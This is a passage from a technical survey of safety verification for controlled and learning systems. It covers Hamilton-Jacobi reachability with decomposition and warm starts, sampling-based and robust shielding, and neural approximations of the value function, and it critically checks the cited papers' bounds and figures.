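Weekly and Bayen describe the resulting sets as certified, but their tests measure agreement with another solver. For the three-variable pursuit game, the two unsafe sets differed by 4 cells out of about 11,200. For the four-variable game, the new solver's unsafe set was about 7% smaller under default settings, because the solvers handled the edge of the grid differently and smoothed by different amounts. With the same settings for both, the difference fell below 1%. These comparisons don't show which unsafe set is closer to the true one. An unsafe set that is 7% too small would leave dangerous states certified as safe.

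The quoted speeds also rely on 32-bit arithmetic, which was 21 to 33 times faster than 64-bit. The lower precision had no effect on the set in two and three dimensions and changed at most 0.1% of its cells in four. Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain.

### Splitting the system into parts

Suppose the cart can also roll sideways towards a second wall, with a separate motor and a separate push in that direction. It now has four state variables, a distance and a speed for each wall. Neither pair affects the other, and the cart is safe exactly when it can avoid both walls, so the engineer can solve two problems with two variables each. At 100 points per dimension, this needs 20,000 points instead of 100 million.

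The parts can share variables as long as each part is *self-contained*, meaning that its rates of change depend only on its own variables and inputs. For example, a car's heading affects both its eastward and its northward position, so the heading can belong to both parts.

When the parts of a system share a control, analyzing them separately can classify an unsafe state as safe. Suppose the cart's brakes provide 2 m/s² in total, in whatever direction the controller chooses, and there is no disturbance. The cart is 4.5 m from each of two perpendicular walls and approaches each at 4 m/s. With full braking away from either wall, the cart would stop approaching that wall within 4 m, so both analyses classify it as safe. But the two distances add up to 9 m, and their sum shrinks at 8 m/s. The brakes can slow this decrease by at most 2.83 m/s², when they pull equally away from both walls. The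 sum would therefore have to shrink by 11.3 m before the decrease stopped, so the cart will hit at least one wall.

The error arises because hitting *either* wall counts as failure, and the calculation for each part gives it the full brakes. If failure required both coordinates to be in a bad range at once, as with a crate on the floor, taking only the states that are unsafe for both parts would err on the cautious side. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) proves a related result for systems with disturbances. When a system can reach its goal through either part, every state in the combined set can reach the goal, though the set may omit some states that can. Such omissions are harmless for a goal, but omitting states from an unsafe set means certifying states that lead to failure.

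If a variable links the parts, the engineer can treat it as a disturbance, an approach that Bansal and colleagues review. Suppose the brakes lose up to 0.5 m/s² as they heat up. Tracking their temperature would add a third state variable. Treating the whole loss as a disturbance keeps the model at two, but with W = 0.6 the assumed stopping distance from 4 m/s grows from 5.71 m to 8.89 m, even when the brakes are cold.

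### Starting from an earlier solution

The grid algorithm normally starts from V = κ, the distance to failure. When the disturbance set changes slightly, the old value function is usually a better starting point, and using it is called *warm starting*. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) proves that the converged result is always conservative and, for many common problems, exact.

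After τ seconds of backward computation, a warm-started V is the smaller of two quantities: the smallest distance to failure during those τ seconds, and the old value at the state where the trajectory ends. The standard computation uses only the distance to failure, so including the old value can lower the margin but can't raise it.

The table gives the distance that the computation requires for the cart at 4 m/s after each horizon. The push limit either rises from 0.6 to 0.8 m/s² or falls from 0.8 to 0.6 m/s².

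| Horizon | W rises, standard start | W rises, warm start | W falls, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.00 m | 5.71 m | 6.67 m |
| 1 s | 3.40 m | 6.20 m | 6.12 m |
| 2 s | 5.60 m | 6.51 m | 5.80 m |
| 3 s | 6.60 m | 6.66 m | 5.71 m |
| 4 s | 6.67 m | 6.67 m | 5.71 m |

When W falls, every intermediate result is safe to use because it requires at least the 5.71 m the cart needs. When W rises, the warm start gets close to the answer sooner, but its results are too short until it converges. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) proves this pattern more generally. Each iteration keeps the system safe if the starting guess is conservative, but only makes it less unsafe if the guess is wrong.

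The update rule in the grid algorithm described earlier adds h · min{0, H} to V, so V can never rise, and the last column would stay at 6.67 m forever. The engineer has to use V ← min{κ, V + hH} instead, which lets V rise again up to the limit κ.

Even with the right rule, a warm start can converge to a safe set that is too small. Suppose the wall moves back by a metre, and the cart can brake to a halt but can't reverse. The old value for a stationary cart is now a metre too low, and since the cart can't leave that state, further iterations never correct it. The computed safe set therefore stays a metre farther from the wall than necessary.

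The speedup from warm starting depends on the problem. In the 2019 paper's examples, which included a quadcopter whose mass and disturbances changed, warm starting was 1.6 times faster than the standard method.

### From a coarse grid to a fine one

A warm start can also come from a coarse solution of the same problem. The engineer can run a coarse grid to convergence, interpolate its values onto a fine grid, and continue from there. With four state variables, halving the number of points per dimension cuts the work by a factor of about 32, so the coarse run adds little computation.

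The conditions of the warm start still apply. For the cart at 4 m/s with W = 0.6, the half-metre grid requires 6.43 m and the quarter-metre grid requires 6.07 m. If V can't rise, the finer grid keeps the 6.43 m and the extra computation doesn't improve the result. A coarse grid can also miss a narrow obstacle. The limit κ restores the obstacle only if the fine grid has a point inside it, and the engineer then has to wait until the correction has spread to all the states that lead there.

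### The Hopf formula for linear dynamics

For linear dynamics, the Hopf formula gives the value at a single state without a grid. Let z' = Fz + Ku + Gw, and let J be the margin to failure at one chosen moment, τ seconds ahead. Then

V(z, τ) = max over p of { p·e^(Fτ)z − J*(p) + ∫₀^τ max over u of min over w of p·e^(Fs)(Ku + Gw) ds },

where J*(p) is the largest value of p·y − J(y) over all states y. The formula requires J to be convex, as it is for a single wall or a single convex obstacle, and further conditions apply when control and disturbance both act.

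For the cart, J is the distance x, and J* is infinite unless p = (1, 0), where it is zero. That leaves one candidate for p, and the formula becomes

V = x − vτ + (2 − W)τ²/2,

the value that the differential equation gave earlier for a cart that has not yet stopped. In general, the computer has to search for p, which has as many components as the state. With ten state variables, it searches over ten numbers instead of filling a grid of 100¹⁰ points. Bansal and colleagues report that the method's developers suggest starting the search from several points, because it can get stuck. Where the formula holds, each p gives a lower bound on V, so a search that stops too early understates the margin, which is the safe kind of error.

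Taking the smallest V over all τ can overstate the margin for a whole run, because each V is computed with the best control for its own moment τ. If steering left is best for one moment and steering right for another, no single control achieves both values. The smallest V is correct for the cart because full braking is best for every moment.

Mapping the whole boundary takes a separate search for each state. For nonlinear systems, Weekly and Bayen cite methods that bound the error of a linear model and treat it as an extra disturbance, which makes the safe set smaller.

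### A quadcopter with ten state variables

Herbert and colleagues combined splitting, warm starting and coarse grids for a simulated quadcopter. The model has three positions, three speeds, two tilt angles and two variables for the tilt rates. Near hover, the x-direction obeys

p' = v,  v' = g tan θ + d,  θ' = −8θ + ω,  ω' = −10θ + 10S,

where p is the position, v the speed, θ the tilt, ω its rate variable, S the commanded tilt and d the wind. No variable from the other directions appears. The y-direction has the same form, and the vertical direction has only a height and a speed. The model therefore splits into two parts with four variables and one with two. Each part has its own control, and the constraints limit each variable separately, so the shared-brakes problem does not arise.

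At 50 points per dimension, the unsplit model would need about 10¹⁷ points. At the millisecond per point that Herbert and colleagues assume, the computation would take about three million years. The split model needs 5.76 million points for each large part and 10,000 for the small one.

They computed a safe set for a small wind disturbance, bounded at three standard deviations, and then updated it with a bound learned from simulated wind. The times, in seconds on the 2015 laptop, were:

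| Computation | Splitting only | With warm start | With warm start and coarse grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, x | 5,797 | 5,797 | 143.6 |
| First set, y | 5,645 | 5,645 | 145.6 |
| First set, vertical | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Update, x | 5,752 | 659.4 | 42.3 |
| Update, y | 5,535 | 667.3 | 80.3 |
| Update, vertical | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Computing the first set took 11,444 s in total with splitting alone (the paper prints 9,656 s, which does not match its entries) and 291 s when coarse grids were added. Updating the set took 11,288 s with splitting alone, 1,327 s with a warm start, and 123 s with both a warm start and coarse grids. Running the three parts in parallel would shorten the update to about 80 s.

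In a flight simulation, the computer was also running other tasks, and an update took 206.6 s on average. The quadcopter was following a figure-eight when wind appeared in one corner of the room. The quadcopter retreated to a smaller set V ≥ c until the update finished, then resumed the figure-eight within the new safe set. A fixed linear controller flew the quadcopter, so this test did not involve a learning policy.

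In a second test, a quadcopter model with only height and vertical speed learned to follow a changing altitude, and a safety controller took over whenever the model reached the boundary of the safe set. After a fan-like wind began, warm starting cut the update time from 2.43 s to 0.71 s. When the wind had not changed, it cut the average update time from 2.60 s to 0.13 s. The faster update made little difference to the total delay after the wind began, because collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process took most of the time.

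These results strongly support splitting the system when the physics allows it, but they may not hold for fast manoeuvres, where the directions interact. A learned wind bound can also link the parts. If the bound on the x-wind varies with height, the engineer has to use the largest bound over all heights to keep the x-part self-contained.

### Looking up a value and replacing the set

Once the set is computed, using it takes little computation. The robot finds the grid cell that contains its state and interpolates between the values stored at the cell's 2ⁿ corners, or 16 values for four state variables. It also needs the slopes of V to choose the safe control. The quadcopter's three tables would fit in about 46 MB at 4 bytes per value.

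The stored set remains valid if the disturbance set shrinks or an obstacle disappears, although it becomes more cautious than necessary. If the disturbance set grows or an obstacle appears, the proof no longer applies. In simulations by Shih and colleagues, a quadrotor with uncertain dynamics started close to an obstacle. It avoided the obstacle in 85% of trials with a fixed safe set and in 95% when the set was re-estimated at every step. Both sets came from learned policies, so neither came with a proof of safety.

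Retreating to a smaller set works only if the old disturbance bound still holds there. Suppose the floor turns out to be rough within 3 m of the wall, where the push can reach 0.8 m/s², but the push stays within 0.6 m/s² elsewhere. The set V ≥ 3 keeps the cart off the rough part, but requires it to be at least 8.71 m from the wall at 4 m/s. A new computation with W = 0.8 everywhere would require only 6.67 m. If the stronger push could occur anywhere, no set V ≥ c would keep its guarantee.

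Engineers can also store sets for several values of W and switch to the next larger one, but this multiplies the memory by the number of sets and covers only the changes they foresaw. Obstacles are harder to prepare for, because combining sets computed for separate obstacles can be unsafe. For example, the drifting point from the first section might be three seconds away from two overlapping obstacles, one extending from 4 units below the centre line to 2 above it, and the other from 2 below to 4 above. The point can pass above the first or below the second, so its state is in the safe set for each obstacle alone. But together the obstacles block everything within 4 units of the centre line, and the point can't avoid them both because it can move only 3 units in that time.

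Weekly and Bayen propose recomputing the set in every control cycle. They leave to future work what they call the most direct test of this idea, a closed-loop comparison with precomputed sets under disturbances that change during the run. Faster computation would shorten the time spent with an outdated set, but the robot still needs a correct new disturbance bound and may receive it too late. A cart 6 m from the wall at 4 m/s is safe for W = 0.6. If the bound rises to 0.8, the cart needs 6.67 m to stop and is already outside the new safe set, however quickly the solver runs.

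## Sampling instead of verifying, and how to choose

Before each action, Li and Bastani's *robust model predictive shielding* simulates the backup controller under random disturbances from the one state the action would lead to, without ever computing a safe set. The running time depends on the number and length of the simulations, not on the size of a grid.

### One check, step by step

1. *Predict.* Work out the next state under the learned policy's action, leaving out the noise.
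2. *Plan a recovery.* From that state, compute a reference trajectory that reaches a nearby resting point in T steps. The backup controller then follows this plan by solving a small optimization problem at every step.
3. *Simulate.* Run the backup controller N times, with fresh random disturbances each time, including one on the starting state.
4. *Fit boxes.* For each of the T + 1 time steps, draw a box around the N deviations from the reference.
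5. *Compare.* Shrink the constraint set by each box, using the Pontryagin difference, and test whether the reference stays inside what remains. At the last step, do the same with the resting region.
6. *Decide.* If every test succeeds, apply the learned action. Otherwise, let the backup controller act.

The procedure also checks the next state while the backup controller is running, because it defines recoverability for a newly planned recovery, not one already in progress. If the check fails, the procedure plans a new recovery from the current state.

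For the cart, a box is an interval of positions and an interval of speeds. Suppose the push has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s² and takes a new, independent value every 0.02 s. After one second of full braking, a box enclosing 1,500 runs extends about 5 cm and 0.1 m/s to either side of the reference. The worst-case tube for pushes up to 0.6 m/s² extends 30 cm and 0.6 m/s.

### How many simulations

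A box that contains all N simulated states may still miss some states that could occur. With n state variables, Li and Bastani require

N ≥ (n log(2eN/n) + log(4/δ)) / ε².

With probability at least 1 − δ, the box then contains the real state at that time step with probability at least 1 − ε. N appears on both sides of the formula, so the engineer has to solve for it numerically. For n = 2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, N is about 430,000.

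The first term depends on the *VC dimension* of boxes, which is the largest number of points from which boxes can pick out every possible subset. This number is 2n, not n as Li and Bastani state. A one-dimensional box is an interval, and an interval can contain both of the points −1 and 1, either one alone, or neither, so the VC dimension is 2 when n = 1. In n dimensions, boxes can likewise pick out every subset of the 2n points at −1 and 1 on each axis. With 2n in place of n, the formula requires about 703,000 simulations.

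The slip does little harm because the formula requires far more samples than necessary. It comes from a general theorem that allows the fitted box to miss some of the samples, which is why ε is squared. If the box must contain every sample, the number needed grows only as 1/ε. We can show this for the smallest such box by marking off a slab of probability ε/(2n) at each of the 2n outer faces of the distribution. If every slab contains at least one sample, the box misses a probability of at most ε. All N samples miss a given slab with probability at most e^(−Nε/2n), so N = (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ) samples are enough, which is 6,081 for the cart.

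The *scenario approach* does better still. It applies when someone chooses d numbers to minimize a linear cost, subject to convex constraints that come from N random samples. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, state the standard result: if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d),

then, with confidence 1 − δ, a new sample violates the solution with probability at most ε. Finding the smallest box is a problem of this kind, with the 2n end points as the numbers to choose. For the cart, d = 4 and N is about 3,600.

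An engineer who only wants to accept or reject a state can run simulations instead of computing boxes. If the backup controller fails with probability above ε, the chance that K independent simulations all succeed is below (1 − ε)^K. *Recovery-based Shielding*, the Gaussian process method discussed below, quotes a formula of this type from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021): K ≥ ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ε)) + 1.

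| Argument | Simulations for n = 2, ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁶ | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bastani's formula | about 430,000 | one time step |
| The same with VC dimension 2n | about 703,000 | one time step |
| Slabs | 6,081 | one time step |
| Scenario approach | 3,564 | one time step |
| Counting successful runs | 1,376 | the whole recovery |

If a recovery has 20 steps and each optimization takes a millisecond, 430,000 simulations take about 2.4 hours on one processor, and 1,376 take 28 seconds. Both are too long for a check before every action. However, an engineer can compute boxes once and compare them with new obstacles later, provided the deviations are the same from every starting state.

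### From one time step to a whole run

A recovery is safe only if the state stays in the corresponding box at every step, so Li and Bastani sum the error probabilities over all steps. The tube of T + 1 boxes contains the whole trajectory with probability at least 1 − (T + 1)ε, and the sampling error grows to (T + 1)δ. With T = 20 and ε = 0.01, the recovery may fail with probability up to 0.21. By their formula, reducing this probability to 0.01 and the sampling error to 10⁻⁶ would take about 260 million simulations. The scenario approach can treat all 21 boxes as one problem with 84 end points, which reduces the number of simulations needed to about 19,600.

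Li and Bastani's safety theorem covers one action. If the current state is recoverable with probability at least 1 − (T + 1)ε, then so is the next one, unless sampling error makes the check give a wrong result, which has probability at most 2(T + 1)δ. Bastani's deterministic method keeps the system safe forever, because each action leads from one recoverable state to another. Li and Bastani acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee this, because every action has its own chance of failure.

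For a finite run, the engineer can divide the allowed failure probability among the actions. A total of 0.01 over 100 actions leaves ε = 0.0001 for each check, which takes about 138,000 simulations to establish by counting successful runs.

### What the experiments support

Li and Bastani tested a cart-pole and two kinds of particle moving among obstacles, one that could accelerate in any direction and one that had to steer like a car. For each experiment they ran 50 scenarios with three random seeds. The learned policy alone was often unsafe, and a shield that ignored the noise improved it only slightly. With robust shielding, the observed safety was 1.0 on all three systems. The steering particle was the hardest case, and its probability of reaching the goal fell by about 20%.

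A backup controller based on a linear model was just as safe in tests, but on the two nonlinear systems it took over more often and the learner reached its goal less often. A better backup controller therefore improved performance without any change to the learned policy.

The boxes came from N = 1,500 simulations. With four state variables and δ = 0.01, the paper's formula gives ε = 0.16 per time step, or 0.20 with the correct VC dimension. At 0.16, the sum over seven steps exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a recovery of six steps or more. The scenario bound gives a smaller ε of 0.017 per step, but still allows a 23% chance of leaving the tube during a 20-step recovery.

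Even these figures assume that the boxes were computed from the state being tested. To save time, Li and Bastani instead computed them once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them for every state. They also estimated the resting region from long simulations, without proving that the system stays in it. They say that both shortcuts break the guarantee and that the method is still too slow for production systems.

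The evidence for safety is therefore the runs. If the 150 runs on one system were independent, seeing no failures would rule out a failure rate above 2% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Because the noise was bounded, a worst-case proof would have covered all of it.

### Gusts and slopes

Sampling can certify much shorter stopping distances than a worst-case proof, but only if the disturbances average out. For example, without any disturbance, the cart stops from 4 m/s under full brakes in 2 seconds and 4 m. The disturbance is a new independent push every h = 0.02 s, with standard deviation σ = 0.2 m/s². A push w that begins s seconds into the stop changes the speed by wh for the remaining 2 − s seconds, which changes the distance by about (2 − s)wh. Adding the variances of these changes gives σ²h · 8/3, so the stopping distance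 has a standard deviation of about 0.05 m.

The worst case for a 3σ bound is a push of 0.6 m/s² at every one of these moments, which lengthens the stopping distance to 5.71 m, 37 standard deviations above the mean. If the gusts are independent, the worst-case proof requires an extra 1.7 m to cover an outcome that will almost certainly never happen.

If the push comes from an unknown slope, one draw lasts for the whole stop, so stopping does take 5.71 m with a 3σ draw. The table shows the cases between these extremes.

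| How long each push lasts | Standard deviation of the stopping distance | Distance exceeded in 1 stop out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 0.05 m | 4.11 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.10 m | 4.25 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.23 m | 4.6 m |
| The whole stop | 0.4 m | 5.21 m |

Each push has the same distribution in every row, so the engineer can't tell which row applies from a histogram of single measurements. An engineer who assumes independent gusts would expect a cart 4.23 m from the wall to hit it about once in a million stops. If the push actually comes from a slope, the cart hits the wall in roughly 30% of stops. Running more simulations wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would all use the same wrong assumption.

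A simulator that draws one slope per run gives the right answer, but sampling then doesn't shorten the stopping distance. A single draw lies above 3σ with probability 0.13%, so 0.13% of stops exceed the same 5.71 m. The cart fails at every attempt on a floor that is too steep, so ε is now the share of floors on which the check is wrong, not the share of stops that fail on a given floor.

Recordings can help distinguish independent pushes from a slope if they come from several floors. The average over two seconds has a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s² for independent pushes and 0.2 m/s² for a slope.

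An opponent is more dangerous than a slope because it can choose when to act. The sampled tube covers only opponents that behave as the simulator assumes, whereas the Hamilton-Jacobi equation accounts for any behaviour within the disturbance bound.

### Where the samples come from

Smith and colleagues use the scenario approach to certify a learned policy for a simulated drone that has to overtake another and fly through a gate. The model has twelve state variables, far too many for a grid. The simulation has no random disturbance, and the opponent follows a fixed controller. They sample pairs of nearby starting states, apply the same controls to both, and record how far apart the trajectories drift. They use the largest drift to determine how much margin a simulated run needs before they can trust the policy from neighbouring states too.

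With ε = 0.1 and a sampling error of 0.001, the experiment used 158 pairs, and computing the drift bounds took under a second. In 500 test runs, the drone succeeded more often than with any of the alternatives tested. However, the certificate is weaker than it looks, because the proof bounds the drift at each time step separately, then uses all the bounds together without adding up their chances of error, which sum to more than 1 over the simulation's 30 steps. Treating the 30 bounds as a single scenario problem would fix this but require about 740 pairs.

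They also state that the 10% applies to states drawn the way the verification drew them, not to the states the drone meets in flight. If 1% of the sampled region is wrongly certified and reward happens to be high there, a reinforcement learner that maximizes reward may go there on every run. Li and Bastani's full method avoids this problem by testing the state that the next action leads to, although their precomputed boxes partly reintroduce it.

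Sampling was also too slow to run in real time. A decision took 126 milliseconds on average on a workstation with a graphics card, but the drone needed one every 100 milliseconds.

### Learning the dynamics as well

Both methods so far assume a trusted simulator. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* does not need one. It fits Gaussian processes to the observed motion and uses them to predict the recovery. It carries a mean and a covariance matrix forward from step to step instead of simulating many runs. These give an ellipsoid of likely states at each time. If every ellipsoid satisfies the constraints and the last one lies in the resting region, the agent takes the learned action.

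This replaces the sampling formula, so a smaller ε requires no extra computation. The paper reports that sampling would take about 46,000 samples per check for ε = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 0.01, but its formula gives about 460,500. The printed figure matches ε = 10⁻⁴.

To guarantee a whole run, the method gives each step its own allowance εₜ and requires the allowances to add up to the total ε. The allowances can shrink over time so that their sum stays finite even for an endless run. The theorem also assumes that the Gaussian process is accurate to within a known factor and that the predicted distributions are close to normal. The resting region must still be safe for every disturbance in a known bounded set, so the method needs a worst-case computation there.

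The method takes the ellipsoid's radius from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which gives 3.72 standard deviations for εₜ = 10⁻⁴. This radius is correct for one flat wall at one moment, but too small for a recovery that has to respect several limits over many steps. With four state variables, an ellipsoid of this radius contains the state with probability 99.2%, not 99.99%.

Slopes also cause errors here, because the update treats the model's error at each step as independent, while a model that is wrong about the floor stays wrong throughout the stop. For a cart whose model is uncertain by 0.2 m/s² everywhere, steps of 0.02 s would give a spread of 0.05 m in the stopping distance instead of the correct 0.4 m.

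In the experiments, the shielded learner finished training with an observed safety of 1.0 on all ten tasks, averaged over five runs each. It violated constraints early in training, before the model was accurate. Two methods that only penalize or constrain the expected number of violations sometimes earned more reward, but one of them ended with a safety of zero on several tasks. On a hopping robot with eleven state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The robot still stayed upright and collected the full reward for doing so.

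A separate test checked the normality assumption with 5,000 samples per time step. On one obstacle task, 13 of the 21 time steps failed. The departures from normality were small, but 5,000 samples are too few to check a tail probability of 10⁻⁴, which the guarantee depends on.

The analytic check was much faster than sampling for long recoveries. On the cart-pole with a 100-step horizon, it took 6.5 s, while sampling 5,000 runs took 116 s. With a five-step horizon, it took 0.75 s, and sampling 500 runs took 0.68 s. All of these times are too long for a controller that has to act many times a second.

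### Sets of probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) assumes more about disturbances than a bound, but less than a trusted distribution. Disturbances are random, but their probabilities are known only to lie in certain sets. An adversary picks the worst probabilities from these sets and may pick differently at each step. The method requires finitely many states, or a way to group the states into finitely many classes for the purpose of safety.

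For each state s, the engineer computes an upper limit β(s) on the probability of failure. It is 1 in a failed state, and elsewhere it satisfies

β(s) ≥ min over actions of max over allowed probabilities of E[β(next state)].

This resembles the dynamic programming step behind the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, with a probability of failure in place of a margin in metres.

The shield then manages a *violation budget*, the probability of failure still allowed to the learner. Suppose the cart has a budget of 0.02. If it rolls on, it may enter a fast state, where even the best policy fails with probability 0.1. Otherwise, that probability is 0.005. If the chance of entering the fast state, estimated from the data, is 10%, the expected failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0145, which is within the budget. If the data are also consistent with a 20% chance, the worst case is 0.024, so the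 shield forbids rolling on. If braking leaves a failure probability of 0.005, the learner may still choose between rolling on and braking with equal probability, because the worst-case average is then 0.0145.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits meets the required safety level. They also prove that the learner can still earn as much reward as the best safe policy, provided β is exact and, where states are grouped, the groups determine what happened. If the sets come from data, the safety result holds with the probability that all the sets contain the true values.

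They build the sets from Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard way to bound a probability from repeated trials. If 1,000 trials of an action never led to a certain state, the 95% interval for that transition runs from 0 to 0.37%. All the intervals have to be right at once, which widens them. Take the cart's 861 grid points as states, with three actions and ten possible next states for each. That makes 25,830 transitions, and the upper end rises to 1.4%. With 20,000 trials per action it drops to 0.07%, at a cost of about 52 million trials in total. (For a real cart, the intervals would also have to allow for its position between grid points.)

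No number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible, so an extra assumption is needed alongside the data, as with the bounded sets of Zanon and Gros. Here the engineer either states in advance which transitions are possible or assumes that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

The experiments used two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields built from point estimates of the probabilities often missed the required safety level when data were scarce. The robust shields met it wherever they existed, but on one Pacman task the sets built from the smallest samples were too wide for any shield to exist. Rewards rose as the samples grew, approaching those of a learner with the true probabilities. Each safety rate came from only 15 episodes per evaluation, so the proofs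 are stronger evidence than these rates.

### Choosing a method

Many systems face both kinds of disturbance, and the engineer can treat each differently. Suppose the cart faces an unknown slope of up to 0.4 m/s² as well as the independent gusts with σ = 0.2 m/s². A worst-case proof that caps the gusts at 3σ must allow for 1.0 m/s² in total, which gives a stopping distance of 8.00 m from 4 m/s. Simulating the gusts with the slope fixed at 0.4 m/s² in every run gives a distance of 5.15 m, which the cart exceeds in 1 stop out of 100. Fixing the slope at its maximum works here because a steeper slope lengthens the stop regardless of the gusts. In a system where the worst slope depends on the gusts, the engineer would have to search for it.

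The choice of method often depends on the tolerated failure rate. With δ = 10⁻⁶, counting successful runs takes about 1,400 simulations for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and 14 million for 1 in a million. If the disturbance is normally distributed, the set that bounds it needs to widen only from about 3σ to 5σ for a comparable change, but the engineer then relies on the tail of the distribution, which few data can confirm. A physical limit on the disturbance avoids both the extra simulations and the reliance on the tail.

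| Consideration | Sampling suits | A bounded set suits |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | More than about five, with no way to split the system | Up to about five, or a system that splits into small parts |
| Knowledge of the disturbance | A distribution that the engineer trusts, including how long each disturbance lasts | A hard limit, with little known about what happens inside it |
| Persistence | Disturbances that change many times during a recovery | Slopes, wrong masses and other errors that last, or an opponent |
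| Tolerated failure rate | Around 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 per recovery | Lower rates, if a physical limit supports the bound |
| Simulator | Fast and accurate, with the backup controller included | Equations of motion with limits on their error |
| Time available | Enough before each action for thousands of runs, or fixed boxes that apply everywhere | Minutes to days in advance, then a quick lookup before each action |

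## Neural approximations of the value function and how they are certified

Beyond about six state variables, a grid has too many values to store. A neural network that takes a state as input and returns an estimate of V stores only its weights. An extra state variable adds one input, which barely changes the size of the network. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables, a grid with 100 points per dimension would hold 10²⁶ values, while a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about half a million weights and takes up 2 MB.

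An engineer who replaces a grid with a neural network can no longer shrink the error at a known rate by refining the grid spacing. The network's error depends on how training went, and it can be tiny in one region and large in the next.

### Training on the equation's residual

*DeepReach*, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, trains the network on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation itself. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, describe a version that writes the estimate as

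V(z, t) = κ(z) + (T − t) · O(z, t),

where O is the output of the network and κ is the distance to failure. At the final time the second term vanishes, so V starts from exactly the right values. Training draws random states and times, differentiates the network to get the slopes of V, and adjusts the weights to reduce the *residual*

| min { κ − V, ∂V/∂t + H } |,

which is zero for the true value function. The samples come from times close to T at first and then from earlier and earlier ones, since the value at any time depends on the values after it.

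A small average residual doesn't guarantee a good solution. Feng and colleagues trained DeepReach on a drone that moves vertically between a floor and a ceiling, a problem with only three inputs besides time. The mean squared error of V was 7.81, and the learned safe set was far too large. On a racing car with seven state variables, the network's output stayed at κ, so it counted a state as safe if the car was still on the track.

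The cart without brakes from the discussion of viscosity solutions, which rolls towards a wall at 1 m/s, shows how this can happen. Its false solution, D − min{|y|, τ}, has zero residual everywhere except at the ridge along the chalk line. A smooth network would round off the ridge. If it does so over 1 cm on either side, in a room 10 m wide, only 0.2% of random samples land where the residual is nonzero, and the average residual is about 0.001 m/s. Yet for a cart on the line, 3 m from the wall with 4 seconds left, the network gives a margin of almost 3 m when the true value is −1 m. Drawing more samples near the boundary of the safe set, as in the racing experiments with extremals, can speed up training but doesn't rule out such errors.

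Feng and colleagues add training examples labeled with approximate values of V. From a random starting state, their program tries 100 random variations of a control sequence, keeps the one with the largest margin, and repeats this ten times. The best run's margin becomes the label. Apart from time-stepping errors, a label can't exceed the true V, because an actual control sequence achieved it. In the last phase of training, they penalize the network 100 times more heavily for calling a state safe when its label is negative. For the drone, labeling 300 starting states took about a second, and adding them reduced the mean squared error to 0.009.

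### Learning from experience

Reinforcement learning can estimate V from observed transitions, without derivatives or a known equation of motion. If action a takes the system from state s to s′, a common update is

V(s) = (1 − γ)κ(s) + γ min { κ(s), max over a of V(s′) },

where γ is a *discount factor* slightly below 1. (Many papers write h or l for κ.) With γ = 1, this is the dynamic programming step behind the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, for a system without disturbances.

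The update is discounted because with γ = 1 it has many solutions. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) that if κ is clipped to lie between −L and L, any constant below −L is a solution. For the cart with L = 15 m, V = −20 everywhere is a solution, but a useless one. On a grid, the engineer avoids it by starting from V = κ. A network starts from random weights, so it needs an update that leads to the same answer from any start. With γ below 1, each exact update multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate functions by at most γ. Such an update is called a *contraction* and has exactly one solution.

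### What discounting does to the zero level

Rearranging the common update gives

V(s) = min { κ(s), (1 − γ)c + γ max over a of V(s′) },  with c = κ(s).

Two other versions in the literature differ only in c. Akametalu and colleagues use the constant L, which is the largest possible margin. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, in effect use c = 0. (Their full update also checks the margin at several moments within each step.)

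If c is positive and the best next value is slightly negative, adding (1 − γ)c can lift the total above zero, and the update then labels a state safe even though failure is unavoidable. The table shows the distance at which V reaches zero for the cart at 4 m/s, with W = 0.6, full braking, the full push and an update every tenth of a second. The cart actually needs 5.71 m.

| γ | Updates to cut an error tenfold | c = L = 15 m | c = κ(s) | c = 0 |
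|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 2,300 | 5.29 m | 5.66 m | 5.71 m |
| 0.99 | about 230 | 1.99 m | 5.18 m | 5.71 m |
| 0.95 | 45 | 0.00 m | 3.61 m | 5.71 m |

Every error in the third and fourth columns classifies an unsafe state as safe. With the constant L and γ = 0.95, the learned safe set contains every state in which the cart has not yet hit the wall. Raising γ towards 1 during training reduces the error but slows convergence. Akametalu and colleagues offer their formulation as a way to bound the unsafe set from inside and outside, but an engineer who reads off the zero level gets only the inner bound, which misses some unsafe states.

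With c = 0, V is the smallest discounted margin along the trajectory. The discount factors are positive, so they don't change the sign of any margin and the zero level does not move. El-Hajj and colleagues prove this, and also that their update is a contraction whose only fixed point is the discounted value function. Smith and colleagues, whose drone race appeared in the previous section, discount in the same way over a finite horizon.

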